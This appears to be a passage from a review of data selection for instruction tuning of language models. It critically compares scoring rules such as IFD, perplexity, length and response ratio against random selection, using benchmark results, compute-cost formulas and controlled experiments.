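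At 326,000 examples, IFD's poor average is largely due to SQuAD, where the model must extract a short answer from a Wikipedia passage. IFD's model scored 17.0 there, against 81.5 for random selection and 87.9 for balanced random selection. SQuAD's scoring compares the words of the answer with those of the reference and so penalises long replies. Ivison and colleagues had noticed in pilot runs that models could lose points there for correct but wordy answers, and a rule that favours long explanatory answers would make this more likely. Without SQuAD, IFD's average is 38.9, slightly above the 38.3 of random selection but below the 40.8 of the balanced version. On AlpacaEval, IFD's model scored 57.4, against 33.9 for random selection and 43.2 for the balanced version.

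### Tests on newer models

The older rules did better in the results from 2026. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) proposed a new selection rule and compared it with existing ones on Qwen3 base models, selecting 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tülu 3. They had an interest in their own rule but little reason to favor the older ones over random selection. The table shows leads over random selection on six benchmarks with checkable answers and on three with open-ended answers, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

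| Rule | 1.7B, checkable | 1.7B, open-ended | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 0.0 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| InsTag | −0.7 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Deita | −0.1 | +1.7 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| QDIT | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| ZIP | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −3.5 |

Most of the gains are on open-ended answers, the kind that LLM judges grade, and the differences on checkable answers are mostly within a point. All of these results come from single runs. The leads look larger on the eight-billion-parameter model, where IFD was 2.9 points ahead overall, but the random baseline there seems to have gone wrong. It scored 70.4 on school mathematics and 66.7 on MMLU, lower than the four-billion-parameter model's random baseline, which scored 83.5 and 71.7.

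*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a simpler test. The researchers scored 62,562 worked solutions for the structure of their reasoning, and predicted in advance that the top 15,607 would beat a random set of the same size by more than two points. The top set averaged 69.5, the random set 69.0, and the full set 69.5. An earlier comparison in the same project had seemed to favor smaller datasets, but its subsets came from different versions of the corpus.

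Later training can also erase the effect of selection. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions, and another model scored them. Tuning on the four highest-scoring answers to each question gave a small early advantage over tuning on the four lowest. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores on its own answers, models tuned on either set performed about equally well.

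### Why random selection is hard to beat

A random subset keeps the pool's mix of tasks, styles and lengths. If 1% of the pool is requests for legal advice, a random draw of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, give or take 10, even if nobody knows the pool includes such requests. Ranking by a score can change this mix, because some kinds of example score higher than others for reasons unrelated to their value.

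Suppose that a kind of example $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the pool, and that the developer keeps everything with a score $s$ above a cut-off $t$. Its share of the selection is then

$$q_k=p_k\,\frac{\Pr(s>t\mid k)}{\Pr(s>t)}$$

With random selection, $q_k$ equals $p_k$ on average. With a score, a modest difference between kinds of example becomes a large one near the top of the ranking. Suppose a pool is half short edits and half essays, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and essays score one standard deviation higher on average. Edits then make up about 10% of the selection if the developer keeps the top 5%, and about 3% if the developer keeps the top 0.17%. Ivison and colleagues kept 5% and 0.17% of the pool when they took 10,000 examples from 200,000 and from 5.8 million. The calculation suggests one reason why a rule can get worse as the pool grows, even if the score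 ranks the edits perfectly among themselves and the essays likewise.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, looked for this narrowing in real data. They used five measures of difficulty to select from three sets of multiple-choice questions, and tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of each set. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. They then grouped the examples into clusters and measured how much each selection's distribution across clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random selection always differed least. Across selection rules and budgets, the correlation between this difference and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

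That correlation is misleadingly strong because it combines selections of different sizes. A selection of 75% of the data will resemble the whole more closely than a selection of 1%, and will usually train a better model whatever the selection rule. Pandia and colleagues also say they haven't established causation.

Their second, more direct experiment divided the data into as many clusters as the budget allowed examples, and took one random example from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which cover many more subjects, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 combinations of benchmark and budget, and tied in one. Selecting for difficulty did worst at the smallest budget. With 1% of the data, selecting for high perplexity gave a score of 11.5 on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4 for random selection.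 With 5%, the gap was under two points.

Random selection also preserves the pool's faults. In the Tülu 2 pool, 71% of the examples come from one source, Open Orca. Drawing equally from every source raised the average score at 326,000 examples from 44.5 to 47.5, and the mixture Tülu 2's developers put together by hand reached 49.5. Choosing the sources and their proportions by hand therefore beat random selection here, but not in the test with Tülu 3, where the official mixture averaged 73.3 and random selection 74.6.

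### Curated pools and noisy pools

Defenders of selection can reply that these pools were already good. If a developer has removed the bad examples, a quality score has little left to filter out, but it might still be valuable on raw data. The earlier trials partly support this, since IFD's advantage on Alpaca nearly disappeared once GPT-4 had rewritten the answers. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its rule worked best when it kept 50% of Orca-GPT4 and 80% of Evol-Instruct, and attributes these high proportions to the quality of the pools.

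Comparing OpenHermes with WildChat partly tests this reply. Xia and colleagues regard WildChat as the noisier pool, partly because its conversations can jump between unrelated subjects. Averaged over the six existing rules and both models, selection scored 1.7 points below random selection on OpenHermes and 0.5 points below it on WildChat. The smaller gap on WildChat fits the reply, but the rules still didn't beat random selection there on average.

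The Tülu 2 pool is harder to reconcile with the reply. It was unfiltered and of mixed quality, which should have suited IFD and perplexity, but both did badly on it. A score might detect garbled answers well and still ruin the balance between tasks, and an average over seven benchmarks would mostly reflect the lost balance. Adding a known number of bad examples to a pool would separate the two effects, but none of these studies did this.

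Li and colleagues found that a random subset of Alpaca-GPT4 beat the full pool for Qwen2.5 but not for Llama 3, and they saw the same split on their two other pools. The gain from cutting a dataset therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

### When scoring costs more than it saves

Even a rule that beats random selection may be a poor use of computing power. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put the cost of scoring into the problem. A developer with a total compute budget $K$ looks for the subset $S$ that gives the best model, subject to

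$$C_{T(S)}+\sum_{x\in D}C_{v(x)}\le K$$

where $C_{T(S)}$ is the cost of training on $S$ and $C_{v(x)}$ the cost of scoring example $x$. The sum runs over the whole pool $D$, because the developer has to score the rejected examples as well.

Reading a token takes a model about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the scoring model has $N_s$ parameters, the trained model has $N$, and training makes $E$ passes over the data, then scoring the pool costs as much as training on a fraction

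$$\frac{N_s}{3NE}$$

of it. When a model scores its own data and trains for one pass, this is a third. A developer who selects 5% of the pool in this way could have trained on a random 38% for the same cost. With three passes, the scoring costs as much as training on a ninth of the pool, and the random alternative is about 16%.

Yin and Rush tuned more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, for one pass each, on data selected for a particular benchmark. Scoring the pool with a seven-billion-parameter model took about a third as much computation as training that model on the whole pool when they used perplexity, and about 1.8 times as much when they used LESS, which relies on gradients. LESS gave the best results for a fixed number of training examples, but when total computation was fixed, matching words or comparing small embeddings worked better for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.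 The methods that needed more computation came out ahead only at 70 billion parameters, when a seven-billion-parameter model did the scoring. From the fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model should be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity and about 10 times as large for gradients.

A developer can also spread the compute used for scoring over several models. In one analysis, LESS had to be used for 20 target tasks before it beat the methods that need less compute. Training for several passes should also help, since scoring then takes a smaller share of the total compute.

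Diddee and Ippolito calculated the costs of data selection and full training in dollars. Tuning on all of Alpaca cost $15.60 on rented hardware. Selecting from it cost $111 with IFD, $34 with Deita and $13 with GPT-3.5 ratings, not including training on the selected data. On Evol-Instruct, full training cost $216, which was more than selecting with Deita ($130) or GPT-3.5 ratings ($50) but less than selecting with IFD ($427).

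The figures for IFD reflect the code more than the method. IFD reads each example at most twice, which should take about two ninths of the computation of three training passes, yet in this test it took seven times as much as training. The *Superfiltering* comparison reported 161 minutes for scoring Alpaca with a seven-billion-parameter model, whereas Diddee and Ippolito estimated 855.

By the operation counts above, scoring 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes about three times as much computation as training on 326,000 examples for two passes. Even so, Ivison and colleagues found that when selecting roughly 326,000 examples or more, RDS+ gave better models than random selection for the same total computation. They also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model selected data nearly as well as a seven-billion-parameter one.

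The argument that selection takes too much compute is much weaker when the scorer is small. Using GPT-2 to compute IFD for a seven-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as one training pass over 1% of the pool, and counting tokens takes almost none. The only remaining test for these rules is whether they choose better data than random selection.

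## Controlled experiments that isolate one indicator

A selection rule can beat random selection for reasons that have little to do with its indicator, because indicators overlap. Selecting long responses, for example, also yields more essays, more detail and fewer one-word labels, any of which could explain a better model. To find out which property matters, researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant.

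Length also raises a problem of quantity. If a dataset has $n$ examples with an average of $\bar{L}$ tokens, one pass over it trains the model on

$$T=n\,\bar{L}$$

tokens. Most trials fix $n$, so a rule that prefers long examples also gets more training. Fixing $T$ removes this advantage, but then the long examples are fewer. No experiment can change the average length and keep both $n$ and $T$ constant.

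### Long and short reasoning at the same token budget

In *Z1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 107,000 coding problems, each with a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer). They built three training sets of 74 million tokens each, one from the longest traces, one from the shortest and one from a random sample, and tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on each set. They tested the resulting models on GPQA Diamond (198 expert-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming contests) and MATH500 (500 competition problems).

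| Traces | Examples | Mean length | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | Average | Tokens used per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 33,000 | 2,216 | 42.4 | 32.7 | 77.2 | 50.8 | 1,617 |
| Random | 64,000 | 1,156 | 41.9 | 34.1 | 74.4 | 50.1 | 1,390 |
| Shortest | 90,000 | 807 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 73.8 | 49.1 | 1,257 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that trace length is critical, but the model trained on the longest traces scored only 0.7 points higher on average than the one trained on random traces. Its lead on GPQA Diamond was a single question, and random selection scored higher on LiveCodeBench. The long-trace model also wrote about 16% more tokens per answer, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation at test time.

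Selecting by length would have looked better if the sets had been matched by number of examples. A random set of 33,000 traces would contain only about 38 million tokens. Random sets of 16,000 and 64,000 traces scored 48.5 and 50.1, so a set of 33,000 would probably score about 49.3. The longest traces would then lead by 1.5 points, but roughly half of that lead would come from training on more text. Training on all 107,000 traces scored 53.1, so the amount of data mattered more here than whether the traces were long or short.

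### Four metrics and three equal bins

Necula and colleagues applied the same kind of control to ordinary instruction data and compared four metrics. Two of them, total length and response ratio, need only token counts. A third, alignment, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. The fourth, semantic density, gives each token $c$ in a response a weight that falls with its frequency in the dataset's responses,

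$$w(c)=\frac{1}{1+\log(\mathrm{freq}(c)+1)}$$

and averages the weights. With natural logarithms, a token that occurs once has a weight of 0.59 and one that occurs a million times has a weight of 0.07. A high density therefore means unusual vocabulary.

They split the data into low, middle and high bins by each metric in turn, as described earlier for response ratio, and tuned a separate model on each bin. The bins have roughly equal numbers of tokens, counting prompts and responses together. Two base models (Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B), two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), four metrics and three bins make 48 training runs. If a metric is useful, the model tuned on its high bin should be better than the one tuned on its low bin.

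Necula and colleagues trained each model for three passes over its bin and checked it twelve times along the way. At each check, they measured the model's perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, rate its answers to 100 held-out prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. They told the judge not to reward length or polish that the task didn't need. For Natural Instructions, the held-out examples came from tasks that were absent from the training data, so a model could not do well just by having practised the same task.

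Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Its high bin produced clearly lower perplexity than its other bins, and the gap was wider than for any other metric. Alignment and semantic density also separated the bins fairly well, but total length did not. On FLAN, however, neither alignment's nor semantic density's high bin had the lowest perplexity, and alignment's middle bin did better than its high bin.

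To explain this, they looked at where the examples with the highest response ratios fell when they sorted by other metrics. The table gives the percentage in each bin.

| Sorted by | Dataset | Low bin | Middle bin | High bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Natural Instructions | 18.9 | 32.4 | 48.7 |
| Alignment | FLAN | 30.9 | 49.2 | 20.0 |
| Semantic density | FLAN | 17.6 | 29.9 | 52.5 |
| Total length | FLAN | 85.5 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

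In both datasets, the alignment bin with the most examples with high response ratios also trained the best model. Alignment may therefore have looked good on Natural Instructions largely because it picked out these examples. This explanation doesn't work for semantic density, though. Necula and colleagues acknowledge that its high bin held over half of FLAN's high-ratio examples but did not give the lowest perplexity.

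The row for total length shows that choosing long examples differs from choosing examples with high response ratios. In FLAN, most examples with high response ratios are short overall, so keeping only the longest examples would discard nearly all of those with high ratios.

### Removing one metric's best examples

The overlap is only a correlation, so Necula and colleagues did 24 more training runs to test it. They removed the examples in the high response-ratio bin, sorted the rest by alignment and split them into three new bins. Then they did the reverse, removing the high-alignment examples and sorting the rest by response ratio.

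On FLAN with the Qwen model, removing high-ratio examples ended the middle alignment bin's advantage, and the high-alignment bin then did better. The high-ratio examples had therefore caused the middle bin's advantage. Removing high-alignment examples barely changed the curves for response ratio. Necula and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence that training value depends mainly on response ratio, and that alignment is mostly a proxy for it.

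However, this is an easy test for response ratio on FLAN. Only a fifth of the high-ratio examples are also in the high-alignment bin, so removing that bin leaves most of them. The test would be harder on Natural Instructions, where the same removal would take out nearly half of the high-ratio examples. Alignment also has some value of its own on FLAN, because the high-alignment bin produced the best model once the high-ratio examples were removed.

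### What equal token counts leave uncontrolled

Equal bins give every model the same amount of text to read, but the models don't get the same amount of practice at answering. If $\rho$ is an example's response ratio, the share of its tokens that belong to the response is

$$\frac{|R|}{|P|+|R|}=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

which rises with the ratio. By the median lengths given earlier, answers make up about 36% of a typical example in FLAN's high bin and under 3% in its lower bins. These shares are rough, since a few long answers can add many tokens, but the gap is very large.

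Necula and colleagues attribute the advantage to "answer-dense supervision". That makes response ratio a sensible way to choose data under a fixed computing budget, but its success may come more from the quantity of supervision than from the quality of each answer. Bins with equal numbers of *response* tokens would separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues' trace experiment comes closer to this, because all of its 74 million tokens were in the traces. Length made much less difference in that experiment.

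Response ratio also varies by task. In Natural Instructions, the high-ratio examples include more story completion, question writing and sentence rewriting. Models trained on different bins therefore learn different mixes of tasks, so either the task mix or the density of answers could explain the result.

Using perplexity as the main measure may also favour response ratio. If the researchers averaged it over tokens, as is usual, long held-out answers count for more than short ones, and a model trained on longer answers should predict them better. Perplexity can also diverge from the quality of a model's answers, as it did in the LIMA experiments. The judge's scores are weaker evidence for response ratio. The high response-ratio bin scored near the top for all four combinations of model and dataset, but the bins' confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

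Every run used a single random seed and a 10% sample of the training data, about 275,000 examples before the split into bins. The study covers only early training, although perplexity had stopped falling reliably by the end of the runs. Both models have eight or nine billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence about which examples in these two datasets lower perplexity early in training, but it does not show whether a finished assistant would be better.

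Necula and colleagues also warn that filtering can implicitly favor some styles of supervision. If a developer kept only the high response-ratio bin and the model got worse at one-word answers, the average perplexity might not show it.

### A random set with the same instruction lengths

Another way to isolate an indicator is to build a random set that matches the selected one in a property that might explain the indicator's results. Bai and colleagues did this for MADS, their selection rule based on patterns of neuron activation. Longer instructions have more chances to activate neurons, so MADS might simply be choosing long instructions. Its selections averaged 29 tokens per instruction, compared with 17 for SelectIT.

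Bai and colleagues drew a random set from Alpaca-GPT4 with the same distribution of instruction lengths as the MADS selection and tuned Llama-2-7B on it. The model outperformed full-data training by an average of 2.28%, compared with 5.10% for MADS. They conclude that MADS selects better long instructions, not just longer ones.

The gap looks smaller in the underlying scores. The length-matched model averaged 46.5 across the six benchmarks and the MADS model 46.8, and each was ahead on three. The MADS model scored 19.71 on school mathematics and the length-matched model 16.91, and that benchmark accounts for about 2.5 of the 2.8 percentage points between their average improvements. With one random set and one model, the comparison is only modest evidence that MADS adds something beyond length.

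The control also does not show that instruction length caused the 2.28%, because the trial had no ordinary random set of the same size. The trial did not hold response length constant either, although the other experiments suggest that response length matters more than instruction length.

As a statistical control, Bai and colleagues also fitted a model that uses an example's instruction length and number of distinct activation patterns to predict whether MADS selects it. The number of patterns had about 1.9 times the effect of length. This shows that the rule measures more than length, but it doesn't show whether selecting for these patterns gives better training data.

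### Difficulty and diversity in reasoning data

Since 2025, much of the work on selection has been on data for reasoning models, which write long traces before answering. *s1* (2025) describes 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini, selected for quality, difficulty and diversity. To test these criteria, the researchers also tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 random examples, on 1,000 spread evenly across subjects, and on the 1,000 with the longest traces, which they use as a sign of difficulty. The table includes AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems.

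| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, difficulty and diversity | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Even across domains | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Neither trace length nor diversity helped much on its own. The longest traces gave the best result on GPQA Diamond but did slightly worse than random selection on the two mathematics tests, even though longer traces provide more training tokens for the same number of examples. Spreading the examples across domains gave the worst AIME score, perhaps because it left room for fewer competition problems.

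The combined set did well on every benchmark, and on AIME it beat the random and evenly spread sets by more than chance in the test questions would explain. But its lead over the random set was only four problems, with 15 solved against 11. On GPQA Diamond, the combined set didn't clearly differ from any of the others. The full procedure used other signs of difficulty besides trace length, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from adding diversity and how much from measuring difficulty better.

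In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger series of over 1,000 experiments on data for mathematics, code and science. They changed one step of the process at a time, made 31,600 examples with each version and tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. In the experiments on choosing questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the answers.

One filter had GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty. Another had a small OpenAI model answer each question, and kept the questions with the longest answers. A third had GPT-4o-mini rate how closely each question resembled a list of good questions and differed from a list of bad ones. Guha and colleagues also tried methods that needed less compute, which compared embeddings or used fastText, a simple text classifier. The table shows each filter's average score over eight benchmarks minus the average for random questions,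 calculated from the printed scores. The standard error of each average was 0.3 to 0.6 points.

| Question filter | Code questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated difficulty | +3.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Answer length, GPT-4.1-mini | +0.8 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| Answer length, GPT-4.1-nano | +2.5 | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Answer length, GPT-4o-mini | +1.1 | −28.4 | +1.1 |
| Similarity to good questions, rated | +1.9 | +1.1 | +1.5 |
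| Embeddings | −2.8 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| fastText, worst to best version | −1.3 to +0.8 | −2.6 to +0.4 | −2.3 to +1.3 |

Some hand-made indicators clearly beat random selection here, which they rarely did in the replications on general instruction data. But the best one depends on the subject. Rated difficulty helped with code questions and made almost no difference for the other two subjects, where answer length worked better.

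Oddly, training on hard code questions rather than random ones improved the model's scores in mathematics (56.0 against 50.2) and science (46.4 against 40.5), but not on the coding benchmarks, where it scored slightly lower (27.7 against 28.6). No other filter did appreciably better than random selection on coding. Hard coding questions may teach a general habit of careful reasoning, but the experiment wasn't designed to show that.

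The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of indicator. Selecting mathematics questions by the length of GPT-4o-mini's answers reduced the average from 35.2 to 6.8, while the same rule with GPT-4.1-mini raised it to 41.9. A fall that large suggests broken data or a failed run. The longest answers may have come from questions on which GPT-4o-mini got stuck repeating itself.

Guha and colleagues also tested diversity of sources, by drawing the same total number of questions from the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources. For code, two sources gave the highest average, 41.3, and sixteen gave the lowest, 36.4. They conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. But each added source was worse than the ones before it, so quality fell as diversity rose. The best sixteen code sources averaged 35.3 when used one at a time, slightly less than their mixture,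 so the weaker sources may account for the whole decline, without any harm from diversity.

Filtering reasoning data can also make it worse. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions about both images and text, reports that filtering by difficulty and removing very short examples both lowered performance. The researchers attribute the drop to less variety in the answers, and they kept all 583,000 examples. The smaller size of the filtered datasets could also explain the drop.

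### Long and short answers to the same question

All these comparisons of length change the questions along with the answers. Guha and colleagues avoided this in a later step. They had 16 answers to each question and kept either the eight longest or the eight shortest. The questions stay the same, so the mix of tasks and their difficulty can't explain a difference between the two sets. The table also includes a random choice of question-answer pairs and a filter that kept only the answers GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

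| Answers kept | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Shortest | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Random | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |

Training on the longest answers beat training on the shortest by 1.3 points in science, but the shortest did better by 1.0 point in code and 0.6 in mathematics. Long answers also gave the model more tokens to train on, which should have favoured them. Filtering for correctness helped no more than filtering by length, and in mathematics and science it did slightly worse than choosing at random, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini is bad at checking difficult solutions. Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering because no filter clearly beat keeping all 63,200 answers, although keeping them all also meant training on twice as much data.

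Length was therefore a good indicator for choosing mathematics questions but a poor one for choosing between answers to them. A long answer from GPT-4.1-mini probably means that the question takes several steps to solve, and the benefit comes from training on that question. If so, length is a proxy for the number of steps, and it will stop working wherever answers are long for another reason, such as repetition, padding or a pasted document.

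## Correlations between indicator scores and results across many datasets

Researchers can also test indicators across many whole datasets. They compute each dataset's average score on an indicator, tune a separate copy of a model on each dataset, and check whether higher scores go with better models. Yang, Nan and colleagues tested NovelSum this way. The design suits a developer who has to choose between ready-made datasets, and researchers can use the same training runs to compare dozens of indicators. However, the datasets differ in many ways besides their indicator scores.

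If dataset $i$ has an indicator score $q_i$ and the model tuned on it gets a result $s_i$, the Pearson correlation over $n$ datasets is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-\bar q)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-\bar q)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. Suppose four datasets have indicator scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the models trained on them score 50, 51, 52 and 70. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the orders match, but the Pearson correlation is 0.83 because the last model's score is much higher than the others.

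### Predicting a model's loss

An early study of this kind, by Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, tried to predict a dataset's value from nine indicators. These included response length, perplexity, a reward-model score and a measure of vocabulary. Cao and colleagues made 129 datasets of 1,000 examples by mixing four sources in random proportions: Alpaca, OpenAssistant conversations, Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow articles. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on each mixture and measured its loss on 80 instructions with answers from GPT-4. They then fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of indicators that comes closest to the observed losses:

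$$\log L\approx 0.027-0.0078\,\mathrm{Rew}+0.442\,\mathrm{Und}-0.321\,\mathrm{Nat}-0.152\,\mathrm{Coh}$$

$\mathrm{Rew}$ is the average reward-model score. The other three are ratings from UniEval, an automatic evaluator, for how understandable, natural and coherent the responses are. The formula accounts for 52% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss. When Cao and colleagues examined each indicator separately, higher reward scores went with lower loss, while higher perplexity and longer responses went with higher loss.

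One coefficient looks wrong, since it implies that more understandable responses make a model worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that translation tasks may be responsible, but the design offers a simpler explanation. If source $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of a mixture and has an average score of $\mu_s$ on some indicator, the mixture's average is roughly

$$I(D)\approx\sum_{s=1}^{4}w_s\,\mu_s,\qquad \sum_{s=1}^{4}w_s=1$$

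Each of the 129 mixtures draws on four sources, and three of the sources' shares determine the fourth. Every averaged indicator therefore depends on the same three shares, apart from random variation in which examples were sampled. Three shares and a constant can determine only four coefficients, but the regression has five, so the individual coefficients depend heavily on sampling noise, and the 129 mixtures provide much less evidence than 129 separate datasets would.

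The formula may also have worked partly by picking out GPT-4's writing. Cao and colleagues applied it to 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, half with answers from GPT-4 and half with answers from GPT-3.5. Training on the 1,000 examples with the best predicted quality gave a loss of 0.958, compared with 1.001 for 1,000 random examples. But 1,000 random examples from GPT-4's answers alone gave 0.955, so selecting only by which model wrote the answer worked just as well. The reference answers used to calculate the loss also came from GPT-4.

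On the four benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Cao and colleagues found almost no difference between selected and random data. With 10,000 examples, the averages were 58.65 for selected data and 58.74 for random data. With 40,000, they were 59.25 and 58.95.

### Perplexity and length

In a later study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) varied the base model as well as the data. They carried out 1,070 training runs. For their main comparison, they trained each of ten base models, with about seven to nine billion parameters, separately on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples per dataset. They measured how much each model improved on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, exams and open-ended requests.

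Datasets with lower perplexity for the base model led to larger gains across many of the benchmarks and models. Average example length correlated only modestly with the gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and a benchmark had almost no correlation with them (Pearson correlation of 0.112, not statistically significant). Harada and colleagues conclude that models learn best from text that is close to what they have already learned.

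This fits the higher losses for high-perplexity mixtures in *Instruction Mining*, and the replications' poor results when selecting for high perplexity. But the correlation may partly reflect the choice of datasets. Three of the ten were parts of FLAN, which made models worse on most benchmarks. FLAN's answers are often very short, which tends to raise their perplexity. If the three FLAN sets had the highest perplexity, they could have produced much of the correlation.

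Length correlated far more strongly with results in *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of more than 120 public datasets by a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The team tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B in over 600 training runs and tested the models on 22 benchmarks. Average response length had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with results in mathematics and 0.40 with results overall.

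The two studies covered very different text lengths. The datasets that Harada and colleagues used averaged between 22 and 397 words per example, while the average response in OpenThoughts3, one of the strongest datasets in the Shanghai team's comparison, had over 14,000 tokens. Reasoning traces account for that length, so the 0.81 correlation probably reflects worked solutions more than fuller answers to ordinary requests.

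For code, by contrast, response length correlated negatively with results (−0.29). *OpenDataArena* interprets this as a sign that concise solutions are better for programming, although the correlation is weak.

*Instruction Mining* had also found that longer responses correlated with worse models, in its case on general instructions. Cao and colleagues suggest this happened because training cut off some very long examples. Another possibility is that mixtures with long responses contained more wikiHow articles, which are unlike GPT-4's answers to the test instructions.

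### Scores for instructions alone

The Shanghai team also compared scores for the instruction alone with scores for the instruction and response together. Datasets with more complex instructions did not reliably produce better models, and the trend line was nearly flat. Ratings of the whole pair for correctness and completeness correlated positively with results. The team concludes that an example's value depends mainly on its response, and that a good response can make up for a fairly simple instruction.

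Some of the correlations for instructions are hard to interpret as causal. Clarity correlated at −0.51 with results in mathematics, but unclear questions are unlikely to improve a model. Perhaps the datasets with better solutions also contain harder competition problems, which a judge rates as less clear. A score for how likely an instruction is to need multi-step reasoning correlated at 0.54 with results in code and at −0.69 with results in mathematics, where such reasoning ought to matter most. The team suspects that this score does not suit mathematical problems.

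### LIMA's later results

Harada and colleagues included LIMA among their ten datasets. It gave little improvement compared with Alpaca and UltraChat, a large set of conversations that ChatGPT wrote. Every dataset supplied about 1,000 examples, so the comparison tested quality at equal quantity. The equal sizes should have helped LIMA, because the original trial had compared it with the whole of Alpaca.

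The result does not contradict the original trial, though. Zhou and colleagues had asked people which answers they preferred, and LIMA's examples mainly teach a style of answering. Only two of the 12 later benchmarks grade open-ended answers, and both use a language model as the judge. Harada and colleagues also used a cleaned version of Alpaca, with many of the faulty examples removed, and their models were much smaller than the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in the main LIMA result. In their comparison, careful selection by hand still gave no general advantage over 1,000 random examples of cleaned Alpaca.

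In the Shanghai comparison, LIMA did well on a measure called data efficiency:

$$\mathrm{DE}=\frac{S_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{base}}}{|D|}$$

Data efficiency here is the gain in score divided by the number of examples. LIMA was among the most efficient datasets, as was LIMO, a similarly small set of reasoning problems, but larger datasets often gave better final results. The measure strongly favours small datasets. A gain of one point from 1,000 examples counts the same as a gain of 100 points from 100,000 examples, which is possible only if the base model scores zero.

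Small datasets didn't always do worse than large ones, however. In a ranking of 23 datasets on Qwen2.5, LIMO came fourth overall with 817 examples, ahead of several datasets with hundreds of thousands. On Qwen3 it came 14th, and on Llama 3.1 it made the model worse at mathematics.

### Distance from a target domain

In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared 18 metrics in six domains: general text, mathematics, science, medicine, finance and law. For each domain, they tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 8 to 14 candidate datasets and calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the models' results on that domain's benchmarks. The metrics included Deita's two scorers, Superfiltering, perplexity, a reward model and the Vendi score, but not response length.

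Their own metric, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), measures how close a dataset is to a reference dataset for the domain. In medicine, for example, the reference is ReasonMed, a collection of medical reasoning examples. They draw 5,000 examples from each dataset, turn them into embeddings and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of points:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\bar k(A,A)+\bar k(B,B)-2\,\bar k(A,B),\qquad k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

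The function $k$ is 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The bar means an average over all pairs with one member from each collection. Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 within each dataset and 0.7 between them. The squared distance is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2, so the distance is about 0.45. DAS is the negative of this distance, about −0.45. The highest possible score is 0, for a dataset whose examples are distributed just like the reference.

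DAS was the only metric whose average correlation with results was above 0.70 in all three of mathematics, science and medicine. A dataset can still score well on DAS and have wrong answers, because DAS relies on embeddings, which mostly capture what a text is about. Using DAS also requires choosing a target domain and a good reference for it.

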